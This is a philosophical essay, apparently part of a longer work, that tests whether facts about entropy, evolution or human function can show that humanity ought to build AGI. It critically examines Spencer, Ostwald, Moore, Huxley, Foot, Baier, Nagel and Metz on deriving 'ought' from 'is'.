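Because of the is-ought gap, the argument needs P5a, P5b or some other bridge premise, and its supporters can't get one by adding more physics and biology. Making the argument valid isn't enough, because someone who replaced P5b with "A thing ought to resist its function" could validly conclude from the same P4 that humanity ought *not* to make AGI. Supporters therefore have to give some reason for preferring their bridge premise to its rivals.

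But the gap does not show that either bridge premise is false. Almost everybody accepts that people ought not to torture animals for fun, though this does not follow from descriptive premises by logic alone either. Russell compares inferring an ought from an is to inferring the future from the past. Nobody can deduce from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, but that does not show that it won't, or that past sunrises are no evidence. Similarly, a bridge premise might have good support that falls short of proof.

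The gap also does not refute *ethical naturalism*, the view that ordinary natural facts make some moral claims true, without any extra realm of moral facts. Pigden separates three questions: whether moral conclusions follow logically from non-moral premises, whether moral words mean the same as non-moral ones, and whether moral facts are something over and above natural facts. One can answer "no" to all three without contradiction. "Water" and "H₂O" do not mean the same, and logic alone could not have shown that water is H₂O, but chemists discovered that it is. Goodness could turn out to be a natural property in the same way. G. E. Moore's open-question argument attacks definitions of "good" in natural terms, and Aristotelian naturalists connect goodness with the functions of living things, so both bear on the bridge premises rather than on the gap.

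### "If you want more entropy, make AGI"

The defender can also have a modest kind of ought without either bridge premise. Suppose AGI were the best way to produce more entropy. She could then say, "If you want more entropy, make AGI." Engineers and doctors routinely give advice of this form, and it rests mostly on facts about cause and effect. It otherwise needs only the principle that people who want an end should take the best means to it, which most people accept without argument, at least when the end is harmless.

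Like the advice to leave now for the 8:15 train, this applies only to those who want the end, and even they can escape it by giving up the end. Someone who wants to burgle a house quietly should oil the hinges of the back door, but it is not clear that he really ought to, since he ought to stay at home. The principle seems to require him either to oil the hinges or to give up the burglary, and it does not settle which. In the same way, someone who wants more entropy can satisfy the principle by making AGI or by ceasing to want more entropy, so she would need another reason to keep wanting it.

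Few people want entropy for its own sake, and the engineer probably doesn't either. She may well want other things that AGI could bring, such as cures for diseases, and "If you want cures, make AGI" has the same form. That advice is good only if AGI would be a safe and effective way to find cures, and she cannot learn whether it would be from the second law of thermodynamics.

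## Testing the premise that nature's direction is good

"If you want more entropy, make AGI" applies only to people who want more entropy. P5a, the premise that what nature tends towards is good, would make it apply to everyone, because more entropy would then be worth wanting whether or not anyone wanted it. Writers have defended versions of this premise since Victorian times, but the most plausible ones depend on some other value.

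### Spencer on evolved conduct

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer ranks animals by how well they fit their actions to ends. In his account, a microbe swims at random and lives only as long as it happens to bump into food. A cod has to lay a million eggs for two of its young to reach spawning age, while an elephant finds food from a distance and can defend itself. Spencer considers conduct more evolved when it secures more life, which he measures by multiplying its length by its "breadth", or how much activity it contains. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, but it does far less in the same time.

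Spencer then extends the ranking to raising offspring and living with others. A hawk can feed its chicks only by killing smaller birds, so its conduct remains imperfect. Conduct can reach its highest form only in permanently peaceful societies whose members help one another. He compares this ranking with how people use the word "good". They call a knife good if it cuts and an umbrella bad if it lets in the rain, so they use "good" for things that achieve their ends. He concludes that the conduct people call good is "the relatively more evolved conduct".

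However, Spencer recognizes that this conclusion assumes life is worth living. A pessimist who thought life brought more pain than pleasure would condemn whatever prolonged it. Spencer thinks optimists and pessimists agree that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. To test this, he asks whether anyone would call picking pockets a crime if it made the victim happy and improved his prospects.

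The same test applies to evolution. If more evolved conduct always brought more misery, Spencer would have to call it worse. In his theory, happiness makes conduct good, and evolution matters because it tends to produce conduct that brings happiness. So he doesn't hold P5a on its own.

His ranking also depends on what he chose to measure. He places "civilized" people above "savages" partly because a trader carries out more transactions, and more complicated ones. Someone who measured leisure, or how little a people damaged its surroundings, might have reversed the order.

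### Ostwald's imperative and Weber's attack

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's rule about free energy was to use it rather than waste it. He called this the *energetic imperative*, which was also the title of a collection of essays he published in 1912. The name alludes to Kant's categorical imperative, which is to act only on principles that could serve as a law for everyone. Ostwald came to think his rule was better because it covers everything people do, while Kant's covers only how they treat each other. He even derived fairness from it, arguing that unfair acts provoke opposition, which wastes energy.

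Ostwald based the imperative on the second law of thermodynamics, but the imperative goes against the direction the law describes. Free energy tends to run down, so someone who wanted to follow nature would waste it faster. Ostwald wanted people to slow the loss so that they could use the energy for human purposes, so the value comes from those purposes. His derivation of fairness is also doubtful. A fair trial takes more energy than a summary conviction, and a government that frightens everyone into silence may meet little opposition.

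The sociologist Max Weber attacked Ostwald's energetic theory of culture in 1909, in a review that appeared in English in 1984. Weber's *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* accuses Ostwald of four errors:

1. He treats the abstractions of natural science as the standard for all science.
2. He therefore regards other disciplines as backward.
3. He describes as many events as he can as relations of energy.
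4. He deduces values from the facts of his own specialty.

The fourth error concerns P5a most directly. Ostwald judged cultural progress largely by efficiency, the usable energy obtained divided by the raw energy used. For example, a petroleum lamp was 2% efficient and a gas lamp with a mantle was 10% efficient, so switching to the gas lamp gave five times as much light for the same energy.

Weber applies this ratio to things that people value for other reasons. A beautifully made table takes a lot of energy to produce, but it contains no more calories than a lump of wood of the same size. By this measure, the best painter would be the fastest, and hanging and flogging would be better punishments than prison, which needs walls and guards. Weber adds that a consistent follower of Ostwald should only flog chemists but should hang historians, since historians never improve anyone's efficiency.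 If Ostwald rejects these conclusions, he must be using some standard besides energy.

Ostwald could reply that "culturally advanced" just means "energetically advanced". Weber answers that it would then be a tautology to say that culture advances as energy use does. The tautology would also give nobody a reason to want such an advance.

Ostwald's vocabulary makes the step from fact to value easy to miss. He called efficiency *Güteverhältnis*, literally "goodness proportion", although German also has a neutral technical term. Mikkelsen (1984), in the *Translator's Note to "Energetic" Theories of Culture*, calls this a sleight of hand that turns description into positive evaluation. The change from "entropy" to "utility" in Jezos and bayeslord's e/acc *Notes* has a similar effect.

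Weber also objects to Ostwald's claim that the general problem of living things is to secure the longest possible life for themselves, with the species counted as a single entity. Weber asks why he should care about "the species" and how a ratio of energies could oblige him to. Someone could raise the same objection to P5a, under which people should serve an even larger process.

Energy is still important to the study of society. In *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, Stewart argues that sociologists have largely ignored Ostwald because of Weber's dismissive review, and she defends Ostwald's significance for sociology today. But someone can learn from Ostwald how societies depend on energy without accepting his imperative.

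### Moore's open question

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a more general objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought that "good" names a simple property that nobody can define, and he called attempts to define it in natural terms, such as "pleasant" or "more evolved", the *naturalistic fallacy*. People now often use this phrase for the assumption that whatever is natural is good, but Moore was concerned with definitions. His *open-question argument*, applied to evolution, runs as follows:

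1. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be like asking whether more evolved conduct is more evolved.
2. The second question is pointless, but the first is not. People who understand all the words can disagree about the answer.
3. So "good" does not mean "more evolved".

The same argument works against defining "good" as "producing more entropy". Someone who knows how much entropy a fire produced can still ask whether the fire was a good thing.

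Moore thought Spencer was unclear about which view he held. Spencer sometimes writes as if "more evolved" and "better" were the same, and the open-question argument applies directly to that view. Elsewhere he makes pleasure the standard and treats evolution as a sign of it. Moore argued that Spencer then needed to show that more evolved conduct regularly brings more pleasure, and had made little attempt to do so. Moore also warned that "survival of the fittest" refers only to the organisms fittest to survive, which need not be fit for any good purpose.

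William Frankena pointed out a weakness in this argument in 1939. A question can feel open even when the correct answer is yes. For example, someone may talk about her second cousins for years and still wonder whether a second cousin is a person with whom she shares great-grandparents, because the correct definition isn't obvious to her. If "good" had a correct but unobvious definition in natural terms, Moore's question would feel open too, so he can't rule out such a definition just because the question feels open.

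### What evidence for a natural identity would look like

Naturalists can also give up the claim about meaning and say only that goodness is some natural property, as water is H₂O. How chemists established the identity for water helps us judge this reply. When they passed an electric current through water, they got about two volumes of hydrogen for every one of oxygen, whether the water came from a river or a cloud. The structure of the molecule later explained why water dissolves salt and why ice floats. This knowledge also let chemists correct mistakes, such as taking some other clear liquid for water.

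If goodness were entropy production, the acts and events that people are most confident are good should produce more entropy than those they are most confident are bad. But burning a kilogram of petrol produces the same entropy whether the petrol is in an ambulance or an arsonist's bottle. Entropy production should also explain what goodness seems to explain, such as why people trust a kind neighbour, but her heat output doesn't explain that trust.

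Evolutionary success is no better as a guide to what is good. A fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm may have dozens of children by his patients, while a nurse who dies young treating an epidemic may have none. Male lions that take over a pride often kill its cubs, which brings the mothers back into heat sooner and so helps the males leave more young. People don't judge what is good by counting offspring, and if they were wrong about all such cases, it is hard to see which of their moral judgments could be right.

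Science often overturns common opinion, as a defender could point out, but chemists could correct a few mistakes about water only because most people were right about rivers and rain. If a chemist had announced that there was no water in the sea but plenty in petrol, his listeners would have concluded that he was talking about something else.

"Good" also may not work like "water" at all. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", but they aren't disagreeing with us, because their word refers to different stuff. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later imagined a planet whose people use "good" as we do, to praise acts and decide what to do, but apply it to things with a different natural property. Suppose that property is entropy production, and they burn down a library and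 call the act good. Most of us would think we disagreed with them, rather than that they were talking about something else. Some naturalists distrust intuitions about such distant cases. Even if they are right, they still need positive evidence that goodness is identical to a natural property, and there is very little for entropy production or evolutionary success.

### Huxley against the cosmic process

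The biologist T. H. Huxley defended Darwin's theory in public for decades, yet he rejected P5a. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he argued that a society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process", meaning mainly the struggle for existence. Evolution produced cruel impulses as well as kind ones, so a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Learning how both evolved gives us no new reason to prefer the kind ones.

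Huxley also argued that which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might eventually be only lichens and microscopic organisms like those that turn snow red. Someone who believed that whatever selection favoured was good would have to change her idea of goodness when the climate changed.

In an essay published with the lecture the next year, Huxley compared society to a garden. The gardener pulls up weeds and protects plants that the weeds would otherwise crowd out. The philosopher John Dewey objected in 1898 that the gardener is part of nature too, and merely uses some natural forces to control others. Huxley had already admitted that, strictly speaking, ethics is part of the cosmic process.

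Dewey's objection is a bigger problem for P5a than for Huxley. If nature includes what people decide to do, then a worldwide ban on AGI would be as natural as building it, and P5a would give no reason to prefer either. If nature excludes human decisions, a defender of P5a has to explain why the rest of nature should have authority over those decisions.

### Richards and evolved altruism

Huxley's picture of nature was also one-sided, since animals cooperate as well as compete. The historian of science Robert Richards based a more careful evolutionary ethics on this fact in *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986). His argument is roughly this:

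1. Natural selection, acting partly on groups, has given human beings altruistic motives, so that they are disposed to act for the good of their community.
2. Acting for the community's good from such motives is what people mean by acting morally.
3. So human beings ought to act for the community's good.

Richards treats the first step as an empirical hypothesis that might be false. To defend the move to "ought", he points out that people use the word whenever a situation is structured to produce a certain result. For example, someone who sees lightning nearby can say there ought to be thunder. Richards thinks that since evolution has structured people to act for the good of others, they ought to do so. He adds that justification has to stop somewhere in every moral theory, and that in other theories it also ends with an appeal to facts about what people accept.

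The "ought" in the thunder example only makes a prediction, so it is the wrong kind for a moral claim. If no thunder follows, the speaker revises her forecast without blaming the sky. Richards wants to say that a selfish man who fails to help his neighbours has done wrong, but a predictive "ought" would show only that somebody had guessed wrongly about him.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth objected that the theory isn't specific enough. People evolved aggressive motives as well as altruistic ones, and they disagree about who belongs to the community and what is good for it. In the second step of his argument, Richards selects altruism from these motives. If "aggressive" replaced "altruistic" in the first step, nobody would accept the second, even though aggression evolved too. So the moral value in the argument comes from what people think of altruism, whatever its history.

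Even if Richards is right, it does not follow that anyone should make AGI. The engineer wondering about the job would still have to find out whether AGI was likely to be good for her community.

### If the outcome is inevitable

Some current writers stress nature's power more than its goodness. Sutton, for example, forecasts that succession to AI is inevitable. To derive a duty from such a forecast, one needs a premise like P5a, with "what is bound to happen" in place of "what nature tends towards".

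A duty to bring about an inevitable outcome would be pointless, and if people can prevent the outcome, nature has not fixed a direction for them to follow. Even if they can change only when it happens, its likelihood is no reason to hasten it. Every patient will eventually die, and doctors rightly take this as a reason to care about when and how death comes rather than to hasten it.

Weber had already mocked an attempt to derive a duty from a forecast. The historian L. M. Hartmann had proposed that people should advance the process by which society was becoming more collective. Weber noted that the main theories of how socialism develops treat the great capitalist monopolies as early products of that development. Under Hartmann's rule, the financiers and industrialists Jay Gould, John D. Rockefeller and J. P. Morgan would therefore be moral examples.

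Being on the winning side can still matter in practical ways. If the engineer is sure that AGI is coming, she should perhaps save money or learn new skills. People similarly prepare for floods without thinking floods are good.

### If whatever persists is vindicated

The other modern form of P5a is that survival is the only test that counts, so whatever persists has proved its worth. Cancer is a good test case because tumours grow by a kind of natural selection, in which cells that divide faster or escape the immune system leave more descendants. Many tumours also take up sugar much faster than the tissue around them. They capture free energy very well, but nobody thinks this counts in their favour.

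A cancer that began in a single dog thousands of years ago still passes from dog to dog during mating, and it has spread to most parts of the world. Defenders of the premise may reply that tumours don't really persist, since most kill their host and die too, but this one has long outlived its first host. Vets are right to treat it even though it has persisted.

High infant mortality persisted for even longer. Before modern times, roughly half of all children died before they grew up, whereas fewer than one in twenty now die before the age of five. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* mentions nature's "penchant for infant death" as a preference that people have already declined to follow. If persistence were evidence that something is good, there would have been strong evidence in 1800 that high infant mortality was good, because it had lasted for some 300,000 years.

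The defender could say that child mortality is now low, so low mortality has passed the test instead. But this result comes too late to guide anyone. The people who built sewers and gave the first vaccinations acted because they didn't want children to die, and they couldn't have known whether high or low mortality would last.

She could also say that only the growth of life counts, so a tumour or a plague is bad because it holds life back. This answer is more sensible, but she has abandoned the test to reach it. Growth and disease both persist in nature, and she has chosen between them because she values life.

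Persistence can sometimes be evidence that a thing is good. A restaurant that has stayed open for thirty years probably serves decent food, since customers could have eaten elsewhere and bad food would probably have closed it. Nothing similar removes a successful tumour for harming its host, or removed infectious diseases for killing children. Before we treat the survival of a technology or an institution as evidence that it is good, we need to know whether the people it harmed had any power to end it.

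### Why people infer "ought" from "is"

P5a fares badly on cases like these, but it may still appeal to people partly because of how they explain things. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, distinguish *inherent* explanations, which appeal to features of the thing itself, from *extrinsic* ones, which appeal to its history or circumstances. For example, people in the United States typically give roses on Valentine's Day. An inherent explanation is that roses are beautiful. The extrinsic one is that businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk in February.

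Tworek and Cimpian suspected that people think of inherent explanations more easily, and that these make a custom seem necessary and therefore right. They tested this in five studies with 629 participants:

| Participants | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 122 adults | Asked how far they agreed with inherent explanations, and whether common habits such as eating pizza were good or as they should be | Those who favoured inherent explanations approved more of the habits (correlation 0.30) |
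| 112 adults | Asked about typical and untypical behaviour, such as giving roses or sweaters on Valentine's Day | The link appeared only for typical behaviour |
| 80 children aged 4 to 7 | Asked simpler questions, such as whether it is good that money is green | The same link (correlation 0.45) |
| 267 adults | Gave one group extrinsic explanations of various customs and the other group plain facts, then asked about other habits | Average approval was 5.45 out of 9 with the explanations and 5.78 without |
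| 48 children aged 4 to 7 | Gave each child inherent explanations of three facts and extrinsic explanations of three others | Average approval was 0.74 for the first kind and 0.66 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The first three studies show only that the two tendencies are correlated, although the correlation among adults remained after controlling for education and political views. The last two are better evidence that explanations affect approval, because the researchers controlled which explanations people saw or heard. Tworek and Cimpian also repeated the second study with 168 adults, using a plan registered in advance, and again found that the link depended on whether the behaviour was typical. They report that they did not find this pattern in another study, where it was less clear that the typical behaviour was more common.

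The effects are fairly small. In the fourth study, the difference was a third of a point on a nine-point scale. The participants judged customs, not physical or evolutionary trends. Tworek and Cimpian also distinguish between inferring that something is good because it is typical and assuming that it is good because it is natural, and P5a is closer to the latter.

Still, researchers could test whether the same bias affects how people think about technology. "Intelligence spreads because that is what matter does" is an inherent explanation. Part of an extrinsic explanation of recent AI is that engineers designed fast chips for video games, and the chips happened to suit neural networks. If the bias applies here, people who hear the first explanation should be more inclined to think that AGI ought to come than people who hear the second.

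Such a finding would not show that P5a is false. A man who distrusts a footbridge only because he is afraid of heights would distrust a sound bridge too, so his fear is not evidence about the planks. The bridge may still be rotten, and someone has to inspect the planks to find out. Similarly, if P5a would seem right to people whether or not it was true, a defender can't support it by saying that it seems right.

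## Testing the premise that a function gives a reason to act

Even if P4 is true and making AGI is humanity's function, a defender of C still needs P5b, the premise that a thing ought to perform its function. As a claim about everything that has a function, P5b is false. The function of a thumbscrew is to crush thumbs. A rusty one that won't turn is a bad thumbscrew, and in a sense it ought to turn, but that gives its owner no reason to oil it.

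A defender of P5b can exclude the thumbscrew by restricting the premise to functions with the right source. Aristotle and his modern followers look for that source in the creature's own nature. Religious thinkers have more often looked to a maker who created people as part of a plan.

### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, takes it as common ground that happiness is the chief good, and looks for a clearer account of what happiness is. By happiness he means living well rather than feeling cheerful. His argument, in Book I, chapter 7, goes roughly like this:

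1. For anything that has a function, such as a flute-player or a sculptor, doing well consists in performing the function well.
2. Human beings have a function too. It would be odd if carpenters and tanners had one, and eyes, hands and feet had one, but a human being as such had none.
3. This function must be peculiar to human beings. They share growth with plants and perception with horses and oxen, which leaves activity that involves reason.
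4. A good lyre-player does the same thing as any other lyre-player but does it with excellence, or virtue.
5. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue.

Aristotle adds "in a complete life", because one good day does not make a person happy any more than one swallow makes a spring.

The second step is weak. Carpenters have a function because other people want tables, and eyes have one because the rest of the body needs them to get around. Neither fact suggests that a human being as such has a function. In 1972, the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out a different problem with the third step. Human beings are also the only animals that make fire, and perhaps the only ones that kill for fun, so the fact that an activity is peculiar to humans is little reason to do it.

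Someone who accepts P4 might welcome the third step, since no other animal could make AGI, but the same is true of nerve gas. Making AGI is also a poor match for the activity Aristotle wanted, which could fill a whole life. AGI is a project for a small number of specialists, and it would end once they succeeded. A nurse in 1850 could think and act well every day, but she could contribute nothing to making AGI.

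A person can also be good at something without benefiting from it. Castiglia and Cohen, in *Nicomachean Ethics 1.7 (The Human Function)*, generalise Aristotle's examples into the rule that well-being, for a thing with a function, is performing that function as well as possible. But a soldier who is excellent at holding a bridge may die there. Aristotle would answer that acting well is the most important part of living well, so courage benefits the soldier even when it shortens his life. Many people find this hard to accept, but it makes clear that Aristotle was looking for the good of the person who has the function.

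### Deep roots and virtues

Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot revived this approach in recent decades without requiring that the human function be unique. Thompson begins with sentences like those in field guides, such as "Bobcats breed in the spring", which he calls *natural-historical judgements*. Moosavi explains in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* that such a sentence describes how a kind of creature lives and can be true despite exceptions. It is true that frogs' eggs develop into tadpoles and then into frogs, even though most are eaten first, so these judgements aren't statistics.

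Thompson uses these sentences to identify defects. If bobcats breed in the spring and a particular bobcat does not, something is wrong with that bobcat. The standard depends on the kind of animal. *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (2006) gives the example that a worker bee without a sting is defective, but a wolf without one is not.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot adds that the feature must play a part in the creature's life. A peacock's bright tail attracts mates, so a drab one is a defect. She supposes that the blue patch on a blue tit's head has no such role, so a blue tit without it is merely unusual. For plants and animals, this life consists roughly of staying alive and reproducing in the way characteristic of their species.

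Foot then applies the same pattern to the human will:

| | Oak | Human being |
|---|---|---|
| How the kind lives | Oaks grow tall and heavy | People depend on one another for much that they cannot do alone or get by force |
| What it therefore needs | Deep, sturdy roots | People who keep their word |
| The individual | This oak has shallow roots | This man breaks promises whenever it pays |
| Evaluation | Its roots are defective | His will is defective |

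One of Foot's examples is the explorer Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him. He once found the man asleep and could have taken a picture without anyone knowing, but he kept his promise. Foot thinks breaking it would have been a fault even if it did no harm, because human beings need to be able to trust one another in such cases.

P5b depends on whether a defect of this kind gives anyone a reason to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* notes that Foot revised her position on whether moral judgements necessarily supply reasons for action. In the 1970s she thought that a man who did not care about morality might have no reason to be moral, just as someone indifferent to etiquette may have no reason to follow it. By 2001 she held that responding to the right reasons is itself part of being a good human being, so a man who disregards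 his promises is reasoning badly as well as behaving badly. Levy (2009) accepts that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but argues that it is not an adequate foundation for practical rationality.

### The objection from biology

William FitzPatrick's objection is that the functions of living things do not, in general, serve the good of the creatures that have them. He sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*:

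1. To separate a trait's function from a lucky side effect, we have to look at the history of selection that shaped the trait.
2. Selection favours a trait if it spreads copies of the genes behind it better than the alternatives do.
3. This often goes together with the animal's welfare, but not always, and selection ignores welfare that makes no difference to the genes.
4. So organisms are set up, roughly, to pass on their genes, and not to flourish as such.

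Bull elephant seals, for example, grow enormous because the winners of their fights get nearly all the matings. The fights leave many bulls badly scarred, and most bulls never mate at all. If human functions came from the same process, they would be a strange basis for ethics.

Moosavi discusses a related objection about humans. Critics such as Elijah Millgram and Chrisoula Andreou cite research suggesting that natural selection gave humans a taste for dominating others and may have favoured killing infants in some circumstances. By a biological standard, these traits might be natural goods. Other scholars dispute some of this research, but Moosavi observes that better research is unlikely to produce a list of natural goods that happens to match what we already think about justice and kindness.

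Supporters of Foot reply that both objections misunderstand what she was doing. According to *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism*, she used "species" in its everyday sense, not the evolutionary one, and was not trying to derive ethics from evolutionary biology. Woodford (2016) explains that she and Thompson find purposes in the pattern of a creature's life cycle rather than in the history of selection. This is reasonable within limits, since a forester can see that roots hold an oak up without knowing how oaks evolved.

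Micah Lott adds that humans characteristically live by acting on reasons. To know what is good in a human life, one therefore has to know which actions are justified, and laboratory research cannot establish that. Moosavi thinks this answer leads to a dilemma. If biology determines what counts as natural goodness, that goodness is natural but will not match morality. If our judgement about reasons determines it, the match is easy to secure, but it is no longer clear what makes the goodness natural.

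There may be ways out of this dilemma. Moosavi urges both sides to look at recent work on what an organism is, and has elsewhere defended Foot using the organisational theory of function, on which functions do serve the organism's flourishing. Eckert (2025) hopes that new work on teleology and the metaphysics of causal powers will help. But neither side of the dilemma shows that people have a reason to make AGI. If selection determines our functions, making AGI is not one of them, except perhaps in the derived sense in which making any useful invention is. If judgements about reasons determine them, we must already know whether people have good reason to make AGI before we can call it their function.

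### The wolf that asks why

John McDowell's *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if the biology were perfect. By Foot's standard, a wolf that eats its share without joining the pack's hunt is defective. McDowell imagines that a wolf acquires reason and can now think of alternatives to what comes naturally, such as idling through the hunt and eating anyway. The wolf asks why it should help with the hunt.

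The fact that wolves need to hunt together does not by itself give an individual wolf a reason to cooperate. It is a natural-historical judgement, a claim about the species, and such judgements do not automatically apply to each member. Human beings have 32 teeth, but a particular human being may have fewer. Similarly, a particular wolf may do very well by cheating, at least while the others don't notice.

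Foot's supporters can say that the wolf is asking for the wrong kind of answer. A creature that can reason has a different life from one that cannot, and living that life well includes considering others as well as its own needs. They could add that the wolf cannot judge its own nature from a neutral standpoint, because any standard it uses will be one that a reasoning wolf finds convincing.

This is a fair reply to a wolf that thinks only selfish reasons count, and McDowell didn't share that assumption either. In his view, a good upbringing can teach people to see reasons they would otherwise miss. The wolf might come to see that the others have worn themselves out getting the food it is about to eat, which is a good reason to join in. But that reason is fairness to the rest of the pack, and it would be just as good if wolves had always hunted alone until last winter.

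A thoughtful creature can also ask whether it is good that its kind acts as it does. *An Ebola-like microbe and the limits of kind-based goodness* describes an imaginary microbe whose nature is to destroy for its own sake. A microbe that kills efficiently is an excellent specimen, and plausibly bad for that very reason. A follower of Foot would object to judging a form of life from outside, but reasoning creatures do this constantly, and if the microbe could think, it would be odd to forbid it to ask whether it should stop.

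The engineer is in much the same position as the wolf when somebody tells her that human beings make AGI. She can accept this as natural history and still ask why *she* should make it. "Because people will die without it" would be a relevant answer, if true, but "because that is what humans are for" just repeats the claim she was asking about.

### Whose good a function serves

In the tradition that runs from Aristotle to Foot, a function serves whatever has it. Roots keep the oak upright, and good character helps people live well. P5b is plausible here because someone who learns that a habit would help her live well gains a reason to acquire it. The premise is much less plausible if the function serves something other than the thing that has it.

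P4 fits this tradition badly because it gives a function to humanity as a whole. Schwartz (2017) quotes Foot's statement that natural goodness belongs only to "living things themselves and to their parts, characteristics, and operations". Foot evaluates an individual by the way its species lives, so a particular oak can be evaluated by the statement "Oaks have deep roots". Humanity is not a member of any larger species, so there is no similar statement by which to evaluate it.

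A task that ended humanity would be an especially poor candidate for humanity's purpose. The best case for such a task is probably the Pacific salmon, which dies after spawning but would be defective by Foot's standard if it stayed at sea. Making AGI and then disappearing would be different, because the salmon's eggs hatch into more salmon, which continue the way of life that sets the standard. If AGI replaced people, nobody would be left to live a human life, well or badly. The AI systems might have splendid lives of their own, and that could count in favour of making them, but this argument would rest on the value of those lives and not on human nature.

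But making AGI that helped people to live well could be part of a good human life for its makers, as building hospitals is. Foot's standard would favour it to the extent that it was good for people.

### Being made for a purpose

FitzPatrick grants that our functions might be a guide to our good if a benevolent designer had made living things with human flourishing in view. This suggests the other defense of P5b, that people ought to do what their maker made them to do.

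The philosopher Kurt Baier criticised this idea in his 1957 lecture *The Meaning of Life* by separating two senses of "purpose". In the first sense, people have purposes when they act, as when a woman saves money each month to buy a boat. In the second, things have purposes that somebody gives them. A row of trees beside a field has a purpose if a farmer planted it to keep off the wind, but not if the trees happened to grow there.

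A person can have different purposes in the two senses. A prisoner who sews mailbags serves the prison's purpose, while his own is to get out by Christmas. Baier used the distinction to reassure people who feared that science had made life pointless. If nobody made human beings for anything, they lack a purpose in the sense that the trees have one, but they can still have as many purposes as they like in the sense that applies to the woman and her boat.

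He also thought that having an assigned purpose would be nothing to be proud of. Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, quotes his example of a guest at a garden party who asks a man in livery, "What are you *for*?" The question is insulting because it treats the man as a gadget whose own wishes count for little. If there is a maker behind P4, it gives humanity this kind of purpose.

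Nagel (1971) argues in *The Absurd* that learning that other creatures had bred the human race for food would not make our lives meaningful, for two reasons. First, we would not know whether those creatures' lives had any significance. Second, even if being eaten gave our lives a point to them, we might see no point in it ourselves.

Both reasons apply to a plan to produce AGI. Someone who says that our lives matter because they lead to AGI has to explain why AGI matters, and why that should guide people who would rather do something else. AGI might matter because it would feel joy or prevent great suffering, but then the joy or the suffering is what counts, and it would count even if there were no plan to produce AGI.

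Nagel admits that people who serve something larger usually hope to share in it, unlike chickens raised for food. Believers hope to share in the glory of God, and people who join a revolution or a scientific project may feel that it belongs to them too. No doubt some AI researchers feel this way about AGI. Nagel replies that they can step back and doubt the larger purpose, just as they can doubt their own small ones. He thinks justification has to stop somewhere and may as well stop early, since nobody needs a cosmic reason to take an aspirin for a headache or to keep a child's hand off a hot stove.

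In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick thought that some roles in a cosmic plan would be worth having and others would not. It would be no comfort to learn that our role was to feed important travellers from another galaxy, or to serve as a warning to others. A satisfying role would use things we value in ourselves, in a way connected with our reasons for valuing them.

Making AGI does better on Nozick's test than being food, because it draws on intelligence and curiosity. It is less clear that the role would draw on them for the right reasons. People value intelligence partly because it helps them to understand the world and look after one another. If the plan were meant to produce more entropy, human intelligence would serve a different end, like the intelligence of a dog that a farmer uses to round up sheep for slaughter. The role would be more attractive if AGI would carry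 on the search for understanding. Even so, the test only identifies roles we could be glad to have, and a person can be glad of a role without being obliged to take it.

### The purposes of a good creator

A theist can reply that a good creator, unlike a farmer, would want what is good for people and be wise enough to know what that is. Metz examines what he calls *purpose theory*, the view that a life is meaningful to the extent that it fulfils a purpose God has assigned. He criticises the theory, but thinks the charge of disrespect fails against its better versions.

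One form of the charge is that God would be coercing people by threatening them with hell. Metz answers that a state can threaten criminals with just punishment without disrespecting anyone, though he doubts that any finite wrong could deserve eternal punishment. Another form is that heaven is an offer nobody can refuse, like food offered to a starving person. Metz thinks whether such an offer is exploitative depends on what it requires in return. Asking for a kidney would be exploitative, but asking for some part-time work in a soup kitchen is not obviously so.

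Metz responds to Baier's garden party example by suggesting that God might ask people to adopt a purpose instead of ordering them to. A father could tell his adult daughter that he raised her so that there would be another good person in the world, and that he hopes she will share this aim, and she need not feel insulted. Metz also considers a couple who have a child because they want a musician in the family, which might be disrespectful even if they never push the child to practise. He replies that a creator may want a person to be moral and also to pursue purposes of her own.

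These defences work because the purpose they describe is for people to live good lives. They are much weaker if the purpose is AGI. If the father said, "I brought you up so that there would be someone to build my machine", he would sound more like the couple who wanted a musician. If the machine would then take his daughter's place, he would begin to resemble the farmer.

Metz's defence of God's power does not apply to AGI either. Critics say that a God who needed human help would not be all-powerful. Metz answers that even an all-powerful being could not make another person freely choose to act morally. But an all-powerful creator who wanted AGI could make it without us. Such a creator would have a reason to involve us only if something about how we acted mattered, such as whether we chose wisely. Refusing to build a dangerous system might then serve the creator's plan better than building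 it.

Metz's own objection to purpose theory is more abstract:

1. If a relationship with God is the *only* possible source of meaning, God must have some valuable feature that nothing else has.
2. People have goodness, power and knowledge to some degree, so the best candidates are being timeless, unchanging, without parts and without limits.
3. Adopting a purpose, carrying out a plan and responding to what people do all seem to take time and involve change.
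4. So a God who could be the only source of meaning could not assign anyone a purpose.

Metz presents this as a problem that believers should address, not as a refutation. Poettcker, among others, tries to address it in *Defending the Purpose Theory of Meaning in Life*. A believer can also reject the condition in the first step and say that God adds meaning to lives that would have some anyway. That believer could still hold that God's wishes give people reasons to act, which is all P5b requires. So Metz's argument does little to weaken P5b.

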